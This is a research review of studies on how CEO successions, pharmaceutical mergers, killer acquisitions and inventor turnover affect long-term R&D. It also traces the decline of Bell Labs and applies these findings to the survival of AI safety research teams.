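A study of drug companies suggests how a change of chief executive might end a project. In *Excess Commitment in R&D*, Guenzel and Liu (2024) looked at clinical trials that had finished late for reasons apparently unrelated to the quality of the drug. After such a delay, companies became much less likely to abandon the project, as if the time already spent were a reason to continue. The effect was stronger when the current chief executive had started the project, and when the chief executive's pay depended more on the share price.

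The project presumably loses some of its protection when that chief executive leaves, though Guenzel and Liu did not study this. The loss can be good, since the excess commitment they found took money from other investments. It is more dangerous for a long-term safety programme, because a new chief executive has no clinical trials to judge it by.

A successor's technical knowledge probably matters more than whether the successor comes from inside. Working at a company is one way to learn to judge its research, but outsiders from similar industries also did less harm than those from distant ones. For AI companies, whether the change was planned or forced matters most, but the evidence on this is the weakest. The favourable results come mainly from retirements and deaths, so they give little reason to expect the same after a dismissal.

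### What a patent total can hide

Suppose a company obtains 100 patents a year, 60 for chips and 40 for batteries. A new chief executive closes the battery laboratory and moves everyone to chips, and the company still obtains 100 patents a year. Someone who counts only the total would miss the change.

In *Do Outside CEOs Change Firm Strategy More (or Less) Than Inside CEOs?*, Kluppel, Anand and Gbedjemaiho (2022) measured the direction of research separately from its amount. They treated each year's patents as an arrow in a space with 638 dimensions, one for each class of technology, and measured the angle between one year's arrow and the next. If a company doubles its patents in every class, the arrow gets longer but points the same way. In a simple version of the measure, closing the battery laboratory would turn the arrow by about 34 degrees. Their version also accounts for how similar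 the technologies are.

Kluppel and colleagues studied 944 chief executives at 580 US companies between 1992 and 2017. Outsiders changed the direction of research less than insiders did, especially between their third and seventh years in the job, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Outsiders were quicker to change how much the company spent on research relative to sales. Outsiders seem to have been less sure what the laboratories should do instead, and those with a background in technology caught up with insiders sooner. There was no clear sign that more inventors left under outsiders.

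An unusual programme might therefore survive for several years under an outsider who does not know enough to redirect it, as long as its budget is not cut. An outsider whose own position is insecure would not offer much protection, because outsiders who stayed for less than about five years changed direction more than insiders did.

Even the angle would barely change if a company closed a small programme. If the battery laboratory had produced three of the 100 patents instead of 40, closing it would turn the arrow by less than two degrees. A long-term safety team may produce no patents, in which case closing it would change neither the total nor the angle. To detect the loss, an investigator has to choose the programme before the change of chief executive and follow its staff, compute and unfinished experiments afterwards.

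## Studies of drug company mergers: budgets, patents and cancelled projects

Economists who study drug companies can follow single projects in this way because each one passes through recorded stages. A company patents a promising compound, tests it in the laboratory, runs three phases of trials in people and applies for approval. Danzon, Epstein and Nicholson (2004), in *Mergers and Acquisitions in the Pharmaceutical and Biotech Industries*, estimate that about four in five drugs fail in the trials and that the whole process takes 12 years on average. A drug project, like a long-term safety programme, can therefore outlast several sets of managers and owners.

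The industry has also had many mergers. The ten largest companies' share of worldwide sales rose from about 20% in 1985 to 48% in 2002, largely because they bought competitors.

### Budgets and patents after large mergers

*Mergers and Innovation*, by Ornaghi, examined 27 mergers between large drug companies from 1988 to 2004, including Pfizer's purchase of Warner-Lambert. Ornaghi added together the two companies' figures for the year before each deal, then compared the merged company's growth with that of large companies that had not merged.

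R&D spending grew four to eight percentage points a year more slowly at the merged companies than at the others, in the year of the merger and each of the next three. Together, these gaps left spending about 20% lower than if it had kept pace. The patent results are more erratic, with one good year and three bad ones, but overall they imply about 40% fewer patents a year by the end of the period.

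Part of that fall came in the year of the merger itself, when patent applications were already about 15% lower than the comparison would predict and applications that later proved influential were about 27% lower. Most of the discoveries behind that year's applications must have predated the deal, so either the merged companies stopped patenting some of their discoveries or their laboratories were in trouble before the merger.

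The losses were larger when the two companies had worked on similar compounds, possibly because such mergers allow deeper cuts in research staff. Ornaghi also found that patents drawing on both companies' earlier work were not unusually influential, though they should have been if the merged companies had combined their knowledge.

Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale (2019) found in *How mergers affect innovation* that R&D and patenting fell substantially after European drug mergers, both at the merged companies and at their rivals. They identified the rivals from the European Commission's reports on each merger. Haucap and Stiebale's later review, *Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions* (2023), puts the fall in patents within four years at more than 40% for merged companies and 25% for rivals. The fall was mainly in technologies where the companies had previously done overlapping research.

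Their explanation for the rivals is that companies innovate partly to win customers from each other, and a merger can weaken that motive across the whole market. AI companies do some of their safety research for their reputation, so a merger that left customers with fewer alternatives might weaken that motive even at companies outside the merger.

Harm to rivals also makes them a poor comparison group. If merged companies lose 40% of their patents and rivals lose 25%, the merged companies' patents fall by only 20% relative to their rivals'. Haucap and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing both groups with similar companies that no merger had affected. Ornaghi compared merged companies with the rest of the industry, and so may have understated the damage.

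### Matching one troubled company with another

Danzon and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had blamed mergers for problems that had led to the mergers. They found that large drug companies tend to merge when their patents are about to expire and they have few new drugs to replace the lost sales. Such a company would probably have cut research even without merging.

They dealt with this by estimating each company's propensity score, which is its chance of merging given facts known beforehand, such as its size, the age of its drugs and its market value relative to its assets. If two companies each had a 30% chance of merging and only one did, both probably faced similar problems. A later difference in their research budgets is therefore better evidence of the merger's effect than a difference between the merged company and a thriving one.

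Companies with a high score grew slowly whether or not they merged. After adjusting for this, Danzon and colleagues found that R&D grew about as fast at large merged companies as at similar companies that had stayed independent, but operating profit fell well behind in the third year. Since large drug companies pay for research almost entirely out of current earnings, research cuts may have followed after the study's three years ended.

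Matching alone cannot explain why this result is so much milder than the others. Haucap and colleagues also used propensity scores and still found large declines. *Mergers and innovation in big pharma* (Ornaghi, 2009), the published version of the earlier study of 27 mergers, also found large declines, with merged companies doing worse than a matched group. Timing may explain part of the difference. Ornaghi objects that Danzon and colleagues' method leaves out changes in the year of the merger and the year after, when managers have most reason to remove duplicated work. But in Ornaghi's own estimates, only about 40% of the fall in R&D spending came in those two years.

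Matching can only account for recorded information. If a chief scientist knows that the company's best drug is failing, and the board looks for a merger before the news gets out, the company may have the same matching score as a healthy one. An AI company whose researchers had already lost confidence in its leaders would pose the same problem, because the dispute would not appear in its accounts. A merger also involves two companies, and finding a good match for the buyer does not provide a comparison for the company it bought.

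The results for small companies were more varied. Danzon and colleagues estimated that a merger cut R&D by 29% in the first full year at a small company with an average chance of merging, perhaps because combining the companies used up cash. They estimated that a merger raised R&D by 30% at a small company in the deepest trouble, probably because the new owner had money. A small AI laboratory that can no longer afford compute might likewise do more safety research under a richer owner.

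### Why a buyer might end a good project

Company totals don't show which projects the new owners stopped, or why. One motive is to protect a monopoly. The drug company Questcor had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug for infantile spasms. In 2013 it bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor and then did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, argued that the purchase had removed a threat to the monopoly. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) uses its title phrase for purchases made to end the target's project.

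Such a purchase can make sense even if the project is good. Suppose an established company makes $100 million from a drug, and a start-up has a competing drug with a 50% chance of working. Finishing it would cost $25 million. If the drug works, the start-up would make $80 million and the established company's profit would drop to $40 million.

The start-up should continue, since its expected income of $40 million exceeds the cost. But if the established company owned both drugs and the new one worked, it might make $130 million in total, only $30 million more than it makes now. Its expected gain is half of that, which does not cover the cost, so it would stop the project. The established company would still gain by buying the project, because the project is worth $15 million to the start-up, while leaving the start-up alone would cost the established company $30 million on average.

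A buyer with no competing drug would gain the full $80 million from success and have the same reason to continue as the start-up. This let Cunningham and colleagues separate deliberate cancellation from the general disruption of a takeover. Disruption should affect projects whatever the buyer sells, but only a buyer whose products overlap with a project has a motive to cancel it to avoid competition.

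### Following 16,000 drugs

The researchers tracked 16,015 drug projects that began between 1989 and 2010, using a commercial database that records each project's milestones regardless of who owns it. They counted an acquired project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug, on sale or in development, that treated the same disease in the same way. Nearly a quarter of the acquired projects overlapped. Companies rarely announce when they abandon a drug, so the researchers checked for years in which a project had no recorded activity.

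After a purchase, projects that overlapped with one of the buyer's drugs were 23.4% less likely to show activity in a given year than purchased projects that did not. Before the purchase, the two groups had developed at similar rates. Most of the later difference came from projects that stopped at once and never resumed, which suggests cancellation more than delay. The effect was strongest in markets with few competing drugs, as the theory predicts, and disappeared in crowded ones.

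Purchased projects without an overlap were slightly less active than projects nobody had bought. But some of those buyers had a different type of drug for the same disease, and when Cunningham and colleagues excluded these cases, the difference was not statistically significant. A change of owner by itself seems to have done little to projects that did not compete with the buyer's business. This is some of the best evidence against a general claim that turmoil destroys long-term research. It is not conclusive, because buyers may have chosen more promising projects, which could hide some harm.

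The same records allow a test of Michael Jensen's more favourable view of takeovers, on which new owners mostly end poor projects and put the resources to better use. It does badly for the overlapping projects:

- **Choosing the best.** A buyer might keep the best of several drugs and drop the rest, but the effect was even larger when the purchased company had only one.
- **Reusing the technology.** The buyers' later drugs were no closer chemically to the purchased ones than their earlier drugs had been, and the buyers did not cite the purchased companies' patents more often.
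- **Rescuing failures.** Buyers did not pay less for overlapping projects on average, as they presumably would have if the projects were already failing.

Most of the purchased companies' inventors also went to work elsewhere, so the buyers can hardly have wanted the projects mainly for their staff.

Deal sizes also suggest that companies cancelled projects deliberately. Purchases of overlapping projects cluster just below the value at which US law requires companies to notify the competition authorities. Companies eventually discontinued 94.6% of the projects bought just below this threshold and 83.3% of those bought just above it. The researchers found no significant difference around a slightly lower, made-up threshold.

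Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year. They call the estimate conservative, but it implies that more than nine in ten deals had some other purpose. Even the harmful deals may have one benefit, since the hope of selling to a large company encourages people to start new projects.

### More launches under large buyers

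Acquisitions look much better when judged by the share of projects that reach the market, which are the only ones that benefit patients. *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions* (Al-Chanati, Cattivelli and colleagues, 2025) followed 33,099 projects that began between 1995 and 2024. Companies launched 7.7% of the projects that changed hands during development and 3.9% of the others. The researchers work for Cornerstone Research, the kind of economic consultancy that companies hire in competition cases, though they present the views as their own.

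This first comparison is weak because a project must survive for a while before anyone can buy it, whereas the projects nobody bought include many that failed early. Adjusting for each project's starting year, disease and other features roughly halved the gap, but the adjustment left out how far the project had progressed.

Among projects bought from small companies, large buyers launched 9.2% of theirs and small buyers only 3.3%, which is no better than the rate for projects that nobody bought. The study counts a company as large if it has launched at least one drug. If being bought by a large company does help a project, the benefit presumably comes from the buyer's money and experience with late trials, and not from the change of owner.

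Large buyers might pick better projects. Al-Chanati and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking at projects bought within three years of their start, when it is hard to predict which drugs will work. The rates were 7.1% for large buyers and 2.9% for small ones. This makes that explanation less likely, but large companies may still be better judges, or able to outbid small ones for the projects that look most promising.

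| Study | Outcome | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornaghi | R&D spending and patents | Large companies that did not merge | Both lower |
| Haucap and colleagues | R&D spending and patents | Matched companies that mergers had not affected | Both lower, at rivals too |
| Danzon and colleagues | Growth in R&D spending | Companies with a similar chance of merging | Little effect at large companies, mixed at small ones |
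| Cunningham and colleagues | Activity on a project | Projects bought by companies without an overlapping drug | 23.4% less likely |
| Al-Chanati and colleagues | Launch of a drug | Projects bought by small companies | 9.2% launched, against 3.3% |

These results can all be true at once. Suppose large companies buy 100 projects, 25 of which overlap with their own drugs. If they launch 4% of the overlapping projects and 11% of the rest, their overall launch rate is about 9%, close to what Al-Chanati and colleagues found. The overall rate can therefore be high even if companies cancel many overlapping projects, and that study's main results do not separate overlapping purchases from others.

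Patents and drug launches also reflect different stages of research. Companies usually patent a compound soon after discovering it, so patents mostly measure discovery, while launches depend on finishing the development of compounds already found. A merger could reduce discovery and still help a half-tested drug through its last and most expensive trials. Long-term safety research is closer to discovery, so the falls in patents are more relevant to it than the rise in launches.

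The two project studies drew on the same database of drugs, yet Cunningham and colleagues recorded a purchase for 22% of projects and Al-Chanati and colleagues for only 3.5%. The studies cover different periods, and recent projects have had less time to attract a buyer, but that seems unlikely to explain a sixfold gap. Al-Chanati and colleagues could match only 767 of 4,138 deals to a drug in their records, so they may have missed many purchases and counted some projects that changed owners as never sold.

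### What overlap would mean for safety research

The nearest equivalent to an overlapping drug may be safety research that could delay the buyer's product. A team that discovers a dangerous flaw in a new model can cost the company months of sales, so successful research threatens existing income. The buyer's incentives are less one-sided than with drugs, however, because the same discovery could save the company from an accident or a lawsuit.

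Competition may also have the opposite effect in AI. Buyers cancelled overlapping drugs mainly where they had few competitors, because that was where they had the most profit to protect. A delay probably hurts an AI company more when rivals are close behind and customers can switch to another model. The lack of an effect in crowded drug markets therefore gives little reason to expect competition to protect safety research at AI companies.

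A buyer might also close a safety team because it already has one working on the same problem. Whether this is wasteful depends on how similar the teams' methods are. If two teams try unrelated approaches to scalable oversight, and each has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 36%. Closing either team reduces it to 20%. If both use the same method, they will mostly succeed or fail together, and a single team with twice the compute may do better. New managers who see only two teams with similar names could easily mistake unrelated approaches for duplicate work.

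An acquisition may endanger long-term safety research even when the buyer has no competing product. In the theory of killer acquisitions, the start-up and the buyer both want profit, and they disagree about a project only because it would compete with a product the buyer already sells. Long-term safety research often exists because the people in charge value it for reasons other than profit, and a new owner who doesn't share those reasons can end it.

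Before an AI company merges, researchers could list which of its safety programmes duplicate the buyer's work or could delay the buyer's products, then track which programmes close to check how important overlap is. If the new owner closes mostly the listed programmes, overlap matters as it does for drugs. If it closes the others just as often, the closures are more likely due to general disruption or an owner with no interest in the research.

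## Studies of researchers whose employers were acquired

When a new owner closes a research programme, the researchers may continue the work elsewhere. After Glaxo acquired Wellcome, another drug company, in the 1990s, it closed Wellcome's main British laboratory, which had about 1,500 scientists and other staff. A drug project's history ends with such a closure, but patents can show what the researchers did next.

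### Tracing careers through patents

*Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation* (Ornaghi and Cassi, 2026) uses European patent applications to follow 311,358 inventors and matches them to 513 acquisitions of drug companies between 1988 and 2015. It counts a separation if an inventor's next patent was for a different company, and an exit if there was no next patent.

Ownership changes make it difficult to tell from patents whether a researcher changed jobs. A chemist who patented for Pharmacia in 1998 and for Pfizer in 2003 appears to have moved, but may have stayed in the same laboratory, because Pfizer had bought Pharmacia. Ornaghi and Cassi therefore worked out who owned each company in every year and checked a sample of careers against LinkedIn.

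They compared these inventors with others whose employers had not been acquired, and adjusted for when each inventor began patenting, how much they had patented, their technical field and the size of their company. Exit rates were 7.6 to 17.5 percentage points higher at acquired companies, depending on the time windows used to define an exit and link it to an acquisition. Separation rates were 12.2 to 18.9 points higher.

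Both ranges are imperfect measures of harm. Exits include people who retired, became managers or stayed in the laboratory without inventing anything patentable. For separations, patents do not show whether an inventor moved before or after the deal, so Ornaghi and Cassi do not claim that acquisitions caused the moves.

The separation estimate may also be too high because the main estimates do not adjust for the time between an inventor's patents. An inventor counts as affected if the acquisition happened between two of their patents. An eight-year gap is more likely than a one-year gap to include an acquisition, and also more likely to include a change of job, even if the two are unrelated.

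The result for the best inventors is the most worrying. Those in the top fifth for recent patents were normally 18 points less likely than others to stop patenting. An acquisition wiped out this advantage, raising their exit rate by about 22 points more than everyone else's in the main estimates. The range of 7.6 to 17.5 points applies to inventors outside the top fifth, while the same models imply an increase of 20 to 31 points for those in it. If buyers were trying to keep the best people and let the others go, they mostly failed. Ornaghi and Cassi call such deals "manslaughter acquisitions", in contrast to killer acquisitions, because the buyer probably did not intend the loss.

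### What the inventors produced afterwards

To estimate lost output, Ornaghi and Cassi matched each inventor with two others who had started patenting in the same year and had been equally productive, but whose employers had not been acquired.

| Inventors from acquired companies | Number | Their patents over the next five years | Patents of matched inventors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped patenting | 2,453 | 0 | 3.07 | 100% |
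| Moved to another company | 2,675 | 1.51 | 3.72 | 59% |
| Stayed | 6,946 | 3.23 | 4.20 | 23% |
| Stayed and worked with the buyer's inventors | 3,943 | 4.43 | 4.54 | 2% |
| Stayed and did not work with them | 3,004 | 1.66 | 3.73 | 55% |

Ornaghi and Cassi report smaller percentages than those in the table because they divide each loss by all the patents from the five years before and five years after the acquisition. Their figures are up to 42% for those who stopped, just over 30% for those who moved and 11% for those who stayed. The percentages in the table are shares of the later patents only, since an acquisition cannot undo earlier ones. The first row probably overstates the loss because the matched inventors all kept patenting, while some who stopped would have done so anyway.

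The last two rows suggest that a buyer can avoid most of the damage among stayers by having its own researchers work with them. But the inventors in joint projects were already more productive before the deal, with 4.6 patents in five years compared with 3.3 for the rest, so buyers may simply have invited the people whose work was going well.

### A comparison with companies not yet acquired

To reduce selection bias, *The impact of biotech acquisitions on inventor productivity* (Verginer and Riccaboni, 2025) uses only companies that were eventually acquired. Suppose company A is acquired in 2000 and company B in 2006. Until 2006, outcomes for B's inventors help estimate what would have happened to A's without the acquisition. This difference-in-differences comparison is fairer if companies that attract buyers resemble each other, but it fails if B's staff react to their own company's sale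 before it happens.

The study covers 15,318 inventors and 1,375 acquisitions of biotechnology companies between 1990 and 2010. Turnover, which counts everyone who stopped patenting for the merged company, rose by 13.5 percentage points after an acquisition (95% confidence interval 10 to 17). This includes an additional 6.3% who stopped patenting altogether. The number of patents fell by about 13%, and patents weighted by citations fell by about 30% (reported as 13.6% and 35% on a logarithmic scale). The sample leaves out companies that filed no patents after the deal, so it misses laboratories that buyers closed at once.

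The timing helps distinguish between theories of why takeovers harm research. Output fell over the two years after the deals, not before them, and had not recovered after five years. If fear of a takeover had led managers to cut research, output should have fallen earlier. That better fits the theory that broken promises cause the harm, but under that theory long-serving staff should have suffered most. Instead, the estimates imply that departures rose by about 17 points among inventors who had filed their first patent two years earlier, and by about 7 points among those with 20 years' experience. Verginer and Riccaboni suggest that buyers find it harder to judge people with short records. This would be a problem for AI safety, a young field in which many researchers also have short records.

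Inventors whose work resembled the buyer's had no clear advantage. In Verginer and Riccaboni's estimates, inventors who shared at least four technical fields with the buyer were the most productive both before and after the deal. Yet among those who stayed, their output fell by more than that of inventors who shared no field with the buyer, which contradicts Verginer and Riccaboni's conclusion that they became more productive. Departures rose by 11 to 13 points whatever the overlap. These results are a reason to doubt that joint projects explain why some of Ornaghi and Cassi's stayers did so well. A safety team should not count on having similar interests to the buyer's to protect it.

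### Who loses more, movers or stayers?

Verginer and Riccaboni found that output fell more among inventors who stayed than among those who moved, whereas Ornaghi and Cassi found the opposite. The difference matters because, if inventors who move do well, the field benefits from some of what the company loses.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison group. Ornaghi and Cassi compared movers with people who had not changed jobs. Anyone who starts a new job needs time to find collaborators and set up experiments, so the 59% loss includes the ordinary loss from moving. Comparing the movers with people who left companies that had not been acquired would show how much the acquisition added. The full loss is still due to the acquisition if the acquisition caused the move, but not if the inventor was about to leave anyway.

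Verginer and Riccaboni compared each group with its own past. After an acquisition, citation-weighted output fell by 0.35 on the logarithmic scale among stayers and by about 0.14 among leavers. But the leavers had been much less productive to begin with, and they remained so. Verginer and Riccaboni write in their conclusion that leavers were more productive than stayers, but their estimates show only that leavers' output fell less. Some leavers had also left before the deal, so the estimate may miss the part of their decline that came before it.

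A third study, *Monopolizing Minds* (He and Xue, 2025), compared inventors who left acquired companies with inventors who left other companies, and did the same for those who stayed. Among the hardest-hit inventors from acquired companies, those who stayed accounted for nearly all the fall in patents. This supports Verginer and Riccaboni on the effect of the acquisition itself, though inventors who leave still face the usual setback of starting again.

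### Staff who did not choose their new employer

Evidence from technology companies supports the same conclusion. Verginer and Riccaboni report that Kapoor and Lim (2007) found a lasting fall in patents among inventors at semiconductor companies after acquisitions.

In *Organizational Mismatch*, Kim (2020) used American census records instead of patents to study all kinds of staff at high-tech start-ups. The data covered 230,000 acquired workers, 1.6 million ordinary hires and 3,700 acquisitions between 1990 and 2011, according to Recruiting News Network's *The challenge of retaining startup talent after an acquisition*. Somers reports in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why* that 33% of the acquired workers left in the first year, compared with 12% of ordinary hires with similar skills and experience.

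Kim's explanation is that ordinary hires and their employers choose each other, while most acquired workers have no say in the sale and may end up at a company that suits them badly. The published version, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, argues that acquired workers are technically new hires, so other new hires are the right comparison. That comparison is right for a buyer deciding between acquiring a start-up and recruiting. But new hires generally leave more often than established staff, so the 21-point gap probably understates how many extra people left because of the sale.

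Ng and Stuart (2022) also found higher turnover among acquired staff than among ordinary hires at American technology companies. Ornaghi and Cassi report that the difference in both studies was greater for senior, highly educated and well-paid employees, a description that fits many AI researchers.

Departures on this scale can spread expertise as well as destroy it. Several biotechnology companies, including Amylin and IDEC, grew out of Hybritech, a start-up that the drug company Eli Lilly had bought. They later competed with Lilly and helped make San Diego a centre of the industry. Lilly failed to keep these staff, but patients may have gained from their departure.

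### Fewer places to go

Most of these studies attribute the harm to disruption, such as broken-up teams, new managers and clashing cultures. He and Xue propose instead that a merger removes a possible employer. With fewer alternatives, inventors have less power to bargain for a share of what their inventions earn, and so less reason to put effort into inventing.

He and Xue linked patents to tax and payroll records for about 3,300 American mergers between 2005 and 2017. Their sample includes 21,500 inventors at acquired companies and 109,000 at the buyers. For each inventor, they measured how concentrated the job market was in their field and in the places where such inventors usually move.

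He and Xue measure concentration by adding up the squares of the employers' shares of workers in a market. Suppose five companies each employ 20% of the people who work on scalable oversight. The measure is 5 × 0.2² = 0.20. If two of the companies merge, it rises to 0.4² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.28. He and Xue call inventors highly exposed if their market was already concentrated and the merger made it considerably more so.

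At acquired companies, highly exposed inventors filed 0.13 fewer patents a year after the acquisition than other inventors, a fall of about 20% relative to the average. After five years, they earned about 10% less than matched inventors elsewhere, while the less exposed earned about 4% less. The highly exposed were less likely to leave than their matched counterparts, while the less exposed were more likely to. If disruption were the main cause, the inventors whose output fell most should also have left more often.

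Several checks support this explanation. The pattern also appeared among inventors within the same company, but not after mergers that were announced and never completed. The buyers' own inventors also did worse, though their working lives presumably changed less. This last result is weaker support, because *Acquiring Firm Inventors' Performance*, a study of 334 drug company acquisitions, found a similar decline among buyers' inventors and attributed it to the work of absorbing the other company. He and Xue also say that highly exposed inventors captured a smaller share of the value of their patents. That would be the most direct test of their theory, but their December 2025 draft does not yet include the figures.

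He and Xue found that, on average, acquisitions hardly changed the rate at which the acquired companies' inventors left. This conflicts with the increases of 12 to 19 percentage points in Ornaghi and Cassi's study and 13.5 in Verginer and Riccaboni's. The studies differ in the industries they covered, with He and Xue including all of them, and in the records they used. Verginer and Riccaboni count an inventor who stays on the payroll but stops patenting as having left, while He and Xue do not. Payroll records are better evidence of who resigned, so some of the apparent attrition in patent studies may be people who kept their jobs and produced less.

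### Losing a collaborator

A researcher who leaves also affects their collaborators. Resignations are poor evidence of this effect, because people often resign when a project is already in trouble. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, instead used the deaths of 4,714 American inventors aged 60 or younger. They paired each with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents, then compared how the two inventors' collaborators fared.

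Eight years after an inventor died, their collaborators earned 4% less than the comparison group and had 15% fewer citation-weighted patents. The loss was greater for people who had worked closely with the inventor. Colleagues at the same company who had never shared a patent with the inventor did not see the same decline, so the damage came from losing a partner rather than from disruption to the company.

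Jaravel and colleagues found that partnerships become more valuable over time, as people learn to work together. Hiring an equally talented replacement therefore does not restore what the team has lost, and a ten-year partnership is worth more protection than a new one between equally gifted people.

A researcher loses less when a colleague resigns than when one dies, because the two can still talk and perhaps publish together. But if they work for competing AI companies, confidentiality rules may prevent them from discussing most of their work.

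Researchers who leave together may avoid this loss. Baghai, Silva and Ye found in *Teams and Bankruptcy* that inventors who depended heavily on teamwork produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt. However, former collaborators often moved to the same new company, and those who did became more productive. Former members of OpenAI's Superalignment team who joined the same rival may have preserved some of the value of their teamwork.

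### A team of 40

If another company bought an AI laboratory with 40 long-term safety researchers, and they reacted like the drug inventors Ornaghi and Cassi studied, three to seven more of them would stop doing research than otherwise (7.6% to 17.5% of 40). The separation range applies only to people who continue doing research, so about five or six more of the remaining 33 to 37 would move to other employers. For simplicity, this example ignores ordinary turnover.

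| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stop doing research | 3 | 7 |
| Move to another employer | 5 | 6 |
| Stay | 32 | 27 |
| Output lost to the company | 38% | 48% |
| Output lost to the field | 33% | 42% |

The company loses everything that the eight to 13 departing researchers would have produced, plus 23% of what the remaining researchers would have produced. The field keeps 41% of the output of those who move elsewhere, but this reduces its total loss surprisingly little, because so much of the loss comes from researchers who stop producing research or who stay at the company and produce less.

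These output figures are probably too high. Verginer and Riccaboni counted an inventor's patents wherever that person worked, as did He and Xue, and both studies found a fall of about 13%. That is equivalent to losing about five of the 40 researchers, compared with the 13 to 17 implied by the table. The two studies used different data and different comparison groups, so their agreement is some evidence for the lower figure. Ornaghi and Cassi's method, by contrast, tends to select inventors with long gaps between patents, who would have produced less even without an acquisition. If citations are a fair guide to importance, however, the 30% fall that Verginer and Riccaboni found on that measure is equivalent to losing 12 researchers.

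The number of departures is even less certain. Verginer and Riccaboni's estimate implies five extra departures, with two or three of those people stopping research, while He and Xue's average implies almost none. A team could therefore look stable in a count of resignations while producing much less.

The effect also depends on which people leave. Suppose the 40 researchers work in ten close groups of four, and eight resign. If one person leaves from each of eight groups, 24 of the remaining 32 researchers lose a partner, whereas none do if two whole groups leave. If those 24 each produced 15% less, their combined loss would equal the output of three or four researchers, though this may already be counted in the decline among those who stay.

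### Work that patents miss

Patent records omit much safety research, and studies that rely on them can misclassify the people who do it. A researcher who moves from product development to scalable oversight might stop patenting and be counted as an exit, while one who gives up interpretability to make chips run faster might patent more and be counted as a success. Someone who leaves for a nonprofit or a government institute would usually disappear from the records even if they continued their safety research.

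He and Xue partly solve the problem by also looking at earnings, which should reflect valuable work whether or not a company patents it. Earnings are a less useful measure for safety researchers, who may take a pay cut to continue the same work at a nonprofit. A better approach for them would be to combine employment records with the subjects of their papers, and to ask former colleagues about unpublished work.

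### When many companies want the same researchers

Strong demand for AI researchers should make departures after an acquisition more common. An unhappy drug chemist may have to move to another city or accept a worse job, while an AI researcher with several offers can leave within weeks. The same demand should also mean that fewer researchers leave the field, because few people with such offers need to. A safety team might therefore lose more people than a drug laboratory, though more of those who leave might continue doing research.

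Researchers with several job offers may still not continue to do safety research. Most of the offers may come from companies that want better products, and a researcher who accepts one stops working on long-term safety despite staying in the industry. There are also far fewer jobs studying unreleased frontier models than jobs in AI research generally, because only a few companies have such models. Someone with ten offers may have only two that would let them continue the same experiments.

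A merger between two of those few companies would leave safety researchers with even fewer employers to choose from. More than half of He and Xue's highly exposed inventors worked in computing, information storage and electronic communication. After such a merger, many safety researchers might stay because they had nowhere better to go, and they might find it harder to insist on computing time for their projects. A boardroom fight doesn't reduce the number of employers, so researchers who lose confidence in the winners can still leave for a rival. Resignations should therefore be a better sign of trouble after a boardroom fight than after such a merger.

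## Histories of research laboratories after break-ups and restructurings

The history of a single laboratory can show who stopped paying for research, which subjects the laboratory dropped first and how many years passed before people left. Resignation and patent figures averaged over hundreds of companies obscure this sequence. But such histories are a poor guide to how often turmoil does harm, because most are about famous laboratories that declined. Genentech, a biotechnology company that kept much of its autonomy under its owner Roche, would suggest a different lesson from the laboratories described here.

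### Bell Labs after the telephone monopoly

Until 1984, the Bell System provided more than 85% of local telephone service in the United States. Its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor and won several Nobel prizes. The local telephone companies paid for this research through a revenue levy that state regulators had approved, according to the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006). Regulation also guaranteed the Bell System a return on its investments, so spending more on research could raise its income.

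In 1974 the government sued to end the monopoly, and the break-up took effect in January 1984. The parent company, AT&T, kept most of Bell Labs but lost the local companies and the levy they paid. It now had to pay for research out of its own revenue while competitors tried to take its customers.

For several years the research staff saw little change. They numbered about 1,200 in 1991, the same as in 1984, according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs Reorganizes Research for More Competitive Environment* (1991). Research still took about 10% of the laboratory's budget, which had grown from $1.6 billion in 1981 to $2.9 billion. AT&T still paid for at least 90% of the research from central funds, so researchers did not yet depend on the business units for money.

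Bell Labs' priorities changed in July 1990, when its head of research, Arno Penzias, told staff that the era of university-style research was over. Managers planned to move from 60% physical sciences and 40% software to the reverse within about five years, which meant cutting physics staff by 15% to 20%. Physicists flooded universities with applications, but few could leave at once because jobs were scarce. Scores of veterans quit in the early 1990s. So many went to the University of California, Santa Barbara, that former colleagues called it Bell Labs West, according to MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs*.

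Research priorities changed more than six years after the break-up, and most of the attrition came later still. A count of researchers in 1987 would have shown no harm, and a study that stops three or five years after a merger could miss a decline this slow. But the delay also makes the decline harder to attribute to the break-up. AT&T had divided itself into business units in 1989, and Penzias reorganised research to serve them. That restructuring may have been the more direct cause, though AT&T might not have needed it without the competition that the break-up created.

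Managers tried to protect some basic research by gathering scattered groups into one physics laboratory, which grew by about half to 120 researchers. William Brinkman, who ran the physics division, told Physics Today that one aim was to secure its long-term future. This seems to have worked for about a decade. In the late 1990s the laboratory had about 140 researchers, and nearly half of its work had a time horizon of more than 20 years.

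Bell Labs went through a second break-up in 1996, when AT&T turned its equipment business into a separate company, Lucent. Lucent took the Bell Labs name and most of the researchers, while about a quarter stayed with AT&T. Lucent put its headquarters inside the laboratory and featured Bell Labs in its slogan, and basic research in physics recovered for a while. Long-term research survived this change of control under a new owner that valued it and had money.

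Lucent's revenue then collapsed in the telecommunications slump of 2001. Bell Labs was down to about 600 researchers, half as many as in 1999, according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks* (2001). Only about 60 people still did basic research in the physical sciences, compared with 110 a few years earlier and 300 to 400 in the late 1970s. Some of the researchers who left Bell Labs had moved to Agere, a new company that Lucent was spinning off. Agere had taken 275 Bell Labs scientists, but soon laid off many of them.

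Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. Two years later, Feder (2008) reported in *The bell tolls for Bell Labs* that only a few scientists at Bell Labs still worked on fundamental physics. The head of research objected that about 20% of his 850 staff did undirected research in other fields. Dick Slusher, who had worked there for 41 years, remembered the instructions changing from "Do good physics" to helping the company, and finally to finding work that outsiders would fund.

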